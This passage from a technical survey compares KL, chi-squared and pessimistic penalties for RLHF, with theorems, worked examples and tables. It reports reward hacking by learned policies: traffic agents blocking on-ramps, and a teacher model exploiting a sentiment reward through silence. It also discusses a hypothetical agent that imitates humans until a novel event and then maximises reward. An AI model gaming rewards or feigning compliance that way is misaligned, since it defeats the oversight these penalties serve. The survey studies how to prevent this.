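The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy:

loss = − average of log σ(β log z_winner − β log z_loser), where z = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

The *link function* turns a probability ratio z into a reward, and here it is log z. *Chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO) replaces log z with z + log z. The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and log z from a KL penalty of equal strength. A pure chi-squared penalty would not work here, because it gives zero probability to responses whose reward is below a threshold, and we can't infer from a zero how far below the reward was. χPO also clips the difference between the two implied rewards to [−2R, 2R].

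For n comparisons between responses from the reference policy, Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the differences between implied rewards. The only coverage coefficient in the bound is that of the good policy π*, so this is a single-policy guarantee. It requires the right β, which depends on the unknown C(π*). A β chosen without that knowledge still gives a guarantee, but with C(π*) in place of its square root.

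The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that some candidate policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective. The factor e^(2R) is 7.4 for R = 1 and 22,026 for R = 5. It arises because a comparison gives little information about the size of the reward gap when one response nearly always wins. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, single-policy coverage isn't enough for any method. Huang and colleagues construct two preference patterns that can't be told apart using the data, even though the data cover a policy with the best worst-case win rate. Every algorithm falls short by at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it has.

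An example with four responses illustrates the weakness of KL. A good response has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and one has reward 1 and the other reward 0. A filler response with reward 0 takes up the remaining probability. The reward class allows either rare response to be the valuable one. There is about a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one.

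With a KL penalty, the odds of the wrong rare response against the good one are exp(1/(2β))/n. Once β falls below 1/(2 log n), the wrong response is more likely than the good one, and the policy loses about a quarter of a point or more compared with always giving the good response. A large β leaves too much probability on the filler.

In this small example, a KL penalty can still do well with the right β. For n = 10,000, β ≈ 0.11 loses only about 0.01. But a chi-squared penalty with β ≈ 0.25 loses about 0.0001, a hundred times less. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which the KL penalty fails at every β.

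In an experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR task). GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
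| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO collapses at the smaller β and χPO does not. But comparing them at equal β favours χPO, because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the same KL penalty that DPO applies. At each method's best setting in the table, the win rates are 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. The experiment supports the claim that χPO tolerates a small β and long training, but not that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

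### Errors with heavy tails

The coverage inequality is useful only if the mean squared error under the reference policy is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what a KL penalty can do when some errors are very large. They write the learned reward as r̂ = r + X, where X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as it does for power laws such as 1/x².

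Kwa and colleagues first prove that one can raise the mean of any heavy-tailed distribution as far as one likes while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. They extend this result to language models, where each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and almost no KL divergence. A second theorem covers light-tailed quantities, whose mean can change only by a limited amount for a given KL divergence. That change shrinks to zero with the divergence. So if the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous average learned reward while their average true reward hardly differs from the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*,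 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The reference policy then gives a response with an error above 1,000,000 once in 10¹² samples. Let a new policy raise this probability to 10/t, or one in 100,000, and otherwise respond exactly as before. Its KL divergence is

10⁻⁵ · log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) · log(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00015 nats.

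Errors above t average 2t under this distribution, so the overrated responses add about 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20 to the mean reward. Raising the threshold from 10⁶ to 10⁹ gives the same gain and reduces the KL divergence to 0.0000002 nats. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy with the 10⁶ threshold changes the average true reward by at most 0.00001.

The same gain requires a larger KL divergence when the error has light tails. If the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising its mean by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

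A chi-squared penalty would discourage the first policy, whose coverage coefficient is about 101. More generally, the mean error can rise by at most √((C(π) − 1) · variance of X under π₀). If the tail is 1/t³, the variance is 0.75, and raising the mean error by 10 takes a coverage coefficient of at least 134, while the KL divergence can still be negligible. This protection requires finite variance, so with a tail of 1/t^1.5 the chi-squared divergence can also go to zero. The 1/t² tail is the borderline case, where a more gradual reweighting can lower the chi-squared divergence, but only slowly.

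An early version of the work, the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, proposes limiting how much the probability of any action can rise relative to the reference. In the 1/t² example, if no response may become more than 100 times as probable, the mean error can be at most 20, which a policy reaches by sampling only from the top 1% of errors.

### When light tails help, and when they don't

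Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true reward of the KL-penalised policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Because exp((r + X)/β) equals exp(r/β) · exp(X/β), under independence the penalised solution reweights the true reward as though there were no error.

They prove similar results for a different kind of optimisation, which accepts only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started, so the failure is not specific to the KL penalty. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and a mild regularity condition holds, the true reward grows without limit.

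This result depends on the error being independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet almost every very high score belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of responses above it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Their paper gives the limit as 0, but responses with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold.) They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why overoptimisation still occurs with light-tailed reward models.

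### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A light-tailed learned reward suggests light-tailed errors, although heavy tails in the error and the true reward could in principle cancel.

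Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. (This assumes a base reward of −0.333. With +0.333, the value printed in the paper's formula, the gain is 0.019.) At the same divergence, a policy could always give a response from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which for normally distributed rewards means a gain of nearly five standard deviations. So this sequence does not provide the large reward gain at a small KL divergence that the theorem describes. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and they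 don't rule out that a stronger search would find heavy tails.

The paper acknowledges that this failure is impossible when rewards are bounded. A model with a finite context window has only finitely many inputs, so its rewards are always bounded, but how much protection this gives depends on the size of the bound. By the Pinsker bound from the first section, a policy 0.00015 nats from the reference can change the mean error by at most 0.009 times the width of the error range. The harm is trivial if that width is 1, but if it is 2 million, the bound is over 17,000 and useless.

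The limit also has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer caps only the average reward, for instance with an S-shaped function, a near-optimal policy can still have near-zero KL divergence and no real improvement. Clipping can also create errors where the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

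The theorems show that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but training might not find them. In a comment on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader argued that the extreme responses would have to occur during training, where their rewards would stand out. The reply conceded the point for current methods, and the post now says that such a policy is "difficult" instead of "impossible" to distinguish from the reference policy by its actions. The remaining worry was future training methods that optimise better and are harder to inspect. In the example above, a response that occurs once in 10¹² samples would be very hard to find. But with a threshold of 1,000, the extreme response occurs once in a million samples, and the same gain requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats.

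### Setting the penalty by the shape of the rewards

If the right amount of caution depends on the rewards, one could adjust it for each prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does this for methods that select among N sampled responses. It uses the *Tsallis divergence*, a family of penalties with a parameter α that gives the KL penalty as α approaches 1 and the chi-squared penalty at α = 2.

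Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they model the probability that a response scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). A large κ means many responses score near the top. With κ = 5, which they call heavy-tailed, 63% of responses score within 0.1 of the maximum. With κ = 0.2, which they call light-tailed, only one in 100,000 does.

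The analysis compares upper bounds on regret, not regret itself. When many responses score near the top, the bound favours α = 2, because aggressive reweighting adds distortion for little gain. It favours α close to 1 when few responses score that high, because only exponential reweighting picks out the rare high-scoring ones. The algorithm uses the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails, to estimate κ from the top √N scores for each prompt. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts.

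Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and parts of MMLU with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. Accuracy under best-of-N and its KL-based variant typically rose and then fell as N grew. Accuracy under the chi-squared version levelled off early but didn't fall. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared version and also avoided the decline. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a test with open-ended instructions, although another reward model stood in for the true reward in that test.

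The early levelling-off may partly come from their formula. At α = 2 it weights each response by 1 + r̂/β and omits the threshold in the exact chi-squared solution, so every response keeps some probability however small β is. In the three-response example, the reward under this formula never exceeds 0.585, compared with 0.658 for the exact solution.

The method also measures the shape of the learned rewards, which is only indirect evidence about their errors. If a prompt is easy and most answers are right, even a perfectly accurate reward model will give many answers scores near the top. Hsu and colleagues note that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

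### Correlated rewards and visited states

A different assumption about the errors leads back to a chi-squared penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. The two can differ by any amount on responses that the reference policy never gives. For any policy that avoids such responses, they prove that

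(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀))/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · (C(π) − 1))],

where σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. Maximising it amounts to maximising the learned reward minus σ̂√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so the theorem also says how strong the penalty should be.

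In the three-response example, the correlation ρ is 0.59, although the reward model is badly wrong about C. The best policy under this penalty answers B 93% of the time and C 7% of the time. By the theorem, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least 0.047, and the actual improvement is 0.079. But computing ρ requires true rewards, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that no general guarantee of improvement is possible. The policy that maximises the bound may be the reference policy itself.

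Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case exactly. They consider every true reward with correlation ρ to the learned one and find the policy whose worst outcome is best. The improvement in the worst case, in units of σ, is

ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C(π) − 1 − g²), where g = (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀))/σ̂.

Subtracting g² removes from the penalty the part of the policy's movement that directly follows the learned reward. For the policy in the example, this formula guarantees the full 0.079. In five test environments, including one with a language model, the newer method had better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is unsurprising because it optimises for the worst case. The two methods were closer on true reward. Part of the improvement came from more thorough training of the network that estimates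 probability ratios, which also helped the older method.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits, rather than to its choice of action in each state. In one of their simulations, the policy gives insulin to a diabetes patient, and the flawed reward puts too much weight on cost. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time stays close to the reference policy at every step, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the penalties on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement in such tasks. For a chatbot that gives a single reply to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

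The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best strength for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Penalty | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic control | Traffic control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | same as on actions |
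| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | same as on actions |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |

Greedy search on the flawed reward did far worse than the reference policy in every setting. In traffic control, where the reward was average speed, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely. In glucose control, basing the penalty on visited states instead of actions mattered much more than replacing KL with chi-squared. For the chatbot, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, the two penalties differed by 0.13. The standard deviation between runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared, so the difference could easily be chance.

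Language models increasingly work as agents over many steps instead of giving single replies. The state then includes files, web pages and other people's replies, and a KL penalty on the model's token choices may no longer limit which states it reaches.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

All these penalties rely on the reference policy being safe to stay close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the reference policy is usually a model trained to predict human text, which only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because it can't rule the action out. A policy can then take the action as often as the imitator does without any KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

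The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible program and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. One such program behaves just like the human demonstrators until something happens that has never happened before, and then maximises the reward. It fits all past data as well as a program that always behaves like the demonstrators, so the data don't reduce its relative weight. If it is 100 bits longer, it keeps about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the human-like program's weight. Switching to it then adds only about 100 · log 2 = 69 nats to a policy's KL divergence from the imitator, in total over the policy's whole lifetime. More training data help only by making new events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

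The chi-squared divergence would be about 10³⁰ for the same switch, so a chi-squared penalty would in effect forbid it. But not every alternative to KL is an improvement. Under a limit on total variation distance, which is based on absolute differences in probability, only the actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference policy imitates people perfectly.

The ideal imitator cannot be computed, and the argument assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that the agent is clever enough to get it. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation, and the student was a copy of Mixtral without this training. After each student reply, the teacher got a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive the reply's sentiment was. Each conversation was 256 tokens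 long, with a strict total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply is neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The first few silences used most of the KL budget. After them, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

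A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to selecting one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy probably differed more from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. Over 256 tokens, the budget averages only 0.04 nats per token, which would look harmless, so Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total instead. The reward was unusually easy to exploit because it added up scores over replies, which favoured conversations with many replies.

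Cohen and colleagues propose applying pessimism to the reference policy instead of the reward. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the demonstrators that is still plausible. If the correct model is among these, an action the demonstrators would never take gets probability zero, and a KL limit towards the imitator is at least as strict as one towards the demonstrators. The imitator's probabilities may sum to less than one, and the agent asks for human help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

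## Theory: whether pessimism and regularisation can replace each other

Jin and colleagues' guarantee relies on pessimism and puts no penalty on the policy. Newer theorems keep the KL penalty and use the learned reward without adjustment. The main result comes from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the paper, "greedy sampling" means using this unadjusted reward, known as the plug-in estimate. The policy still maximises the learned reward minus a KL penalty and keeps some probability on every response, unlike in greedy search.

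### Plug-in estimates under a KL penalty

The proof starts from the limit on exponential reweighting given above. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learned reward can make a response more than exp(1/β) times as probable as it was before. Every policy the method could return therefore has a coverage coefficient of at most exp(1/β).

The proof then works out what an error costs. Write J_β(π) for the average true reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Let π* be the policy that maximises J_β, and π̂ the policy that maximises the same objective with the learned reward. Then

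J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · average of (r̂ − r)² under π′,

where π′ is the penalised optimum for some reward between r and r̂. The error enters as a square because J_β has a smooth peak, and a small step away from a smooth peak costs almost nothing. In greedy search a small error can switch the choice from one response to another, and the loss is then proportional to the error.

Since π′ is itself a penalised optimum, its probabilities are at most exp(1/β) times the reference's. With ε² for the mean squared error under the reference policy, as before,

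J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · exp(1/β) · ε².

More data reduce ε² in proportion to 1/n, so the sample size needed for a loss of at most τ grows as 1/τ. Without a penalty in the objective it grows as 1/τ². For a fixed set of comparisons, Wu and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

n ≥ (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(|R|/δ) / τ,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the failure probability and C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. If the data come from that policy, C is about 1.

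The factor exp(1/β) rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 485 million at β = 0.05. With log(|R|/δ) = 10 and τ = 0.01, the formula requires about 120,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 79 trillion at β = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues also study training that collects data as it goes. In each round, the current policy and the reference policy each answer a new prompt, a labeller picks the better answer, and the algorithm refits the reward and recomputes the policy. The total loss over T rounds grows only as log T, multiplied by exp(1/β) and a measure of the reward class's complexity. Without a KL term in the objective, no algorithm can guarantee slower growth than √T. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5.

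In the simulations, which used six possible responses and β = 1, plug-in estimates did almost as well as optimistic ones. The simulations did not cover the weak penalties at which the theorem's bound becomes large.

### Success on the penalised objective

All of these guarantees concern J_β, and a policy can do well on J_β without earning much true reward. The three-response example shows this when C is the overrated response and ε² = 0.01.

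| β | True reward, learned scores | True reward, correct scores | Loss on J_β | Bound on that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.585 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 0.589 | 0.611 | 0.026 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.666 | 0.263 | 2,203 |

At β = 1 the plug-in policy is nearly perfect by this standard, but its reward is only 0.580, compared with 0.573 for the reference policy and 0.7 for always answering B. Lowering β brings the target closer to 0.7, but the bound soon exceeds the whole reward range.

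A bound on J_β does imply one on true reward. For any comparison policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + loss on J_β.

Lowering β shrinks the first term but makes the bound on the second grow very rapidly. Suppose the comparison policy always gives a response that has probability 0.37 under the reference policy, so its KL divergence is about 1. If ε² = 0.0001, the best choice is β ≈ 0.22, and the two terms add up to 0.26. A hundred times as much data lowers the sum only to 0.15.

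Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves that plug-in estimates can fail when β is small. In the paper's example, one common option has a reference probability of 1/2 and succeeds three times in four. The remaining probability is split among many rare options, each of which succeeds half the time. There are about as many rare options as observations, so most of them appear once or never. Those that succeed on their only trial have an estimated success rate of 100%, and the plug-in policy gives such options at least half of its probability. Its expected loss is at least 9% of the largest possible reward. This result requires β to be below about 1/35 of the reward range, and lower still for very large datasets. With the same KL penalty, a policy based on a pessimistic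 estimate has a loss that shrinks to zero as the data grow.

The number of rare options in this construction grows with the dataset, and so does log |R|, so Wu and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee there. The failure therefore doesn't prove that exponential dependence is unavoidable. Liu also leaves open whether pessimism is necessary when β is large.

In tasks with several decisions, the known bounds without pessimism are much worse. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse two versions of an algorithm for H-step tasks. According to Liu's summary of their results, the bound on the sample size contains a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β) without pessimism and H⁷/β with it. For ten steps and β = 1, these factors are about 6 × 10⁴⁷ and 10⁷.

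### Pessimism under a KL penalty

The weak point of the plug-in proof is the intermediate policy π′, since nobody knows in advance which responses it favours. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use pessimism to remove it. They lower r̂ until it is, with high probability, a lower bound on the true reward, and keep the KL penalty. As the reward moves from r towards this lower estimate, the responses with the largest deductions lose probability, so the average squared error is largest at the start, under π*. This gives

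J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · average of (r̂ − r)² under π*.

The data now need to cover only π*, and the sample size still grows as 1/τ. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the sample size for any method must include a factor of π*'s coverage.

The two results are consistent because π* is also a penalised optimum, so its coverage coefficient can't exceed exp(1/β). The plug-in bound depends on the largest coverage coefficient the penalty permits, while the pessimistic bound depends on the actual coefficient of π*. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, π* makes no response more than 2.2 times as probable as before, but the plug-in bound has to allow for a factor of 22,026.

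One can also omit pessimism by assuming more about the data. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains a 1/n rate for two-player games with a KL penalty and plug-in estimates. The bound grows only as 1/β³ for small β, but the data must cover what happens when either player deviates from equilibrium.

The fast rate still depends on a strong penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) considers S prompts with A possible responses each, where C is the largest ratio π*/π₀. It proves that the best achievable worst-case loss on J_β is about the smaller of SAC/(βn) and √(SAC/n), up to logarithmic factors, and that the pessimistic method achieves it. With SAC = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the smaller term is 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 for any smaller β. Pessimism therefore still limits the loss when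 the penalty is weak, but only at the slower 1/√n rate.

Measured by true reward, each safeguard can compensate for poor tuning of the other. The table shows the policy's true reward in the three-response example when the KL penalty is combined with the earlier count-based deductions, c/√count.

| Deduction strength c | Greedy search | KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.467 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.641 |
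| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.652 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.656 |

When the deduction is large enough, the penalty worsens the result by a little under 0.05. At c = 0.3, where the deduction is slightly too small, it improves the result by 0.64. Someone who trusts the uncertainty estimate has no use for the penalty here, but it protects against a bad estimate and does little harm if the estimate is good.

### Penalties other than the usual KL

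KL and chi-squared both belong to the *f-divergences*, which average f(π/π₀) over the reference policy for some convex function f. For KL, f(z) = z log z, whose curvature is 1/z and fades as the probability ratio z grows. For chi-squared, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, whose curvature is 1 at every ratio. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the curvature never falls below some α > 0, the plug-in estimate's loss on the penalised objective is at most about

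ε² / (αβ).

This bound contains no coverage coefficient and no exponential, and the method needs no pessimism. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the bound is 0.1, compared with 2,203 for KL. The bounds differ because errors in the score change the policy less under a chi-squared penalty. If a response's score rises by a small amount Δ, a chi-squared penalty lets its probability rise by at most π₀Δ/β. Under a KL penalty, the rise can be nearly πΔ/β, where π is the response's current probability, so an overrated response becomes more sensitive to further errors as its probability grows.

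In simulations with two options, Zhao and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as 1/n under both the KL and chi-squared penalties. Poor coverage increased the loss under KL but made no difference under chi-squared.

Coverage matters again once success means true reward. By the same conversion as for KL, with α = 1,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ β(C(π) − 1)/2 + ε²/β,

and the best β makes the right-hand side √(2(C(π) − 1)ε²). This is a single-policy guarantee of the same form as those for InferenceTimePessimism and χPO. For the comparison policy with reference probability 0.37, the bound is 0.018 at ε² = 0.0001, and a hundred times as much data reduces it to 0.0018. The corresponding KL bounds were 0.26 and 0.15. A chi-squared penalty can therefore take the place of pessimism about individual responses in a way that the plug-in theorem for KL does not establish.

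Reversing the KL divergence gives *forward KL*, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which penalises a policy for neglecting responses that the reference policy gives. The optimal policy under this penalty is βπ₀/(λ − r̂), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If β is below 1, a high-scoring response can take a large share of the probability however rare it was under the reference policy, so the ratio bound used in the plug-in theorem no longer holds. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, C gets 75% of the probability, compared with 30% under the usual KL penalty.

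*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds pessimism and recovers the 1/τ sample size with data that cover only the penalised optimum. When each response has its own separate reward, the required sample size grows with the square of the coverage coefficient. The paper leaves open whether this can be improved.

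### Choosing the top-ranked response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) drops the KL penalty from the measure of success. Kang uses "greedy" as Wu and colleagues do, for KL-penalised training on plug-in estimates, but evaluates only the response that the learned reward ranks first, which is greedy search with no pessimism. For comparisons between responses from the reference policy, Kang proves that the expected regret is at most a constant times e^(−cn), so the sample size needed for regret τ grows only as log(1/τ). If new comparisons are collected during training, the total regret stays bounded however long training runs.

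The theorem has three main conditions:

- The class of candidate reward functions contains the true reward.
- Under every reward in the class, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin.
- The choice stays within the reference policy's support, meaning the responses it could give.

A fixed margin means that any reward function that ranks the wrong option highest fits the comparisons worse, on average, by at least a fixed amount. The chance that it fits a random sample as well as the true reward does shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, just as a biased coin becomes less likely to land mostly on the wrong side the more it is tossed.

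The constant c still depends on coverage, even though the stated conditions don't mention it, so the exponential decay can be very slow if the wrong favourite is rare. Suppose the class contains only two rewards in the three-response example, the true one and the one that gives C a score of 1. Both satisfy the margin condition. By a standard likelihood-ratio bound, the chance of fitting the wrong one is at most e^(−0.0006n), so about 7,700 comparisons bring it below 1%. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the same calculation would require about 76 million.

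The margin condition excludes most reward models in use. If a reward that ranks A first is gradually changed into one that ranks B first, the best two responses must tie at some point. A linear model or neural network whose weights can vary continuously therefore violates the condition if two settings of its weights give different best responses. Near-ties between good responses do little harm in themselves, because the second best is almost as good as the best, but the proof of the exponential rate no longer applies.

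The support condition, by contrast, excludes almost nothing, because a language model with ordinary sampling gives every text some positive probability, even gibberish. The first condition rules out errors that more data don't correct, such as the error from fitting a straight line to a curved outcome.

Kang's simulation had six responses and a uniform reference policy, so all six were well covered. Up to 1,000 comparisons, exponential decay fitted the measured regret better than 1/n decay. To get a large enough margin, Kang generated random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which took 47 tries. This guarantees the margin only for the true reward. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class also includes a reward that ties all six responses.

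### An adversary that becomes a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use both safeguards and measure success by true reward alone. Their pessimism comes from an imaginary adversary who chooses the reward function. The adversary wants the policy to score badly but pays for any reward that fits the comparisons poorly. Let L(r) be the Bradley–Terry loss, w a weight and π_b a baseline policy, such as the distribution of preferred responses in the data. The policy solves

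max over π, min over r: w · [average of r under π − average of r under π_b − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + L(r).

The objective includes a baseline because comparisons identify only differences between rewards. If the data contain little information about a response, the adversary can lower its reward with almost no loss of fit to the data, so the policy gains nothing by making that response more likely. Four steps simplify this objective, which looks impractical for a language model in its current form.

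1. Swap the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy then responds.
2. Solve the policy's problem exactly. The best response to r is the KL-penalised solution π_r, with value β log Z averaged over prompts. The adversary's problem becomes: minimise w · [β log Z − average of r under π_b] + L(r).
3. Replace r by β log(π_r/π₀) + β log Z, as in DPO. The log Z terms cancel in the bracket, leaving the average of −β log π_r under π_b plus a constant. In L(r) they cancel too, which turns it into the DPO loss.
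4. Optimise the policy directly, with no separate reward model:

loss = wβ · average of −log π(y | x) under π_b + DPO loss.

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They illustrate it with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a single comparison, in which *a* is preferred to *b*. DPO can reach its minimum by giving *b* no probability, even if half of the probability goes to *c*, a bad response that was not in the comparison. The supervised term moves that half to *a*.

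For N comparisons and β = 1/√N, they prove that the original objective has a regret of order 1/√N against any policy that the data cover. The KL penalty only increases this bound, by β times the comparison policy's divergence. The adversary protects against errors in the reward model, and the penalty mainly makes step 2 solvable. Xu and colleagues keep a reward adversary but drop the penalty.

Huang and colleagues object in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the guarantee for the practical method needs a convex policy class, one that contains every mixture of its members. The policies that a neural network with a fixed architecture can represent generally don't form a convex class. Liu and colleagues allow all policies with the reference policy's support, which form a convex class, and assume that the reward class is convex or behaves as if it were.

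Without such assumptions, step 1 can fail. Suppose two rewards fit the data equally well. Both give a safe response 0.6, but one gives response B a reward of 1 and response C a reward of 0, and the other does the opposite. In the original order, the policy chooses the safe response and earns 0.6 under either reward. In the swapped order, the adversary must commit to one reward first, and the policy then picks whichever of B or C that reward favours, which earns 0 under the other reward. If the class also contains the average of the two rewards, which gives B and C 0.5 each, the adversary chooses it and the policy returns to the safe response.

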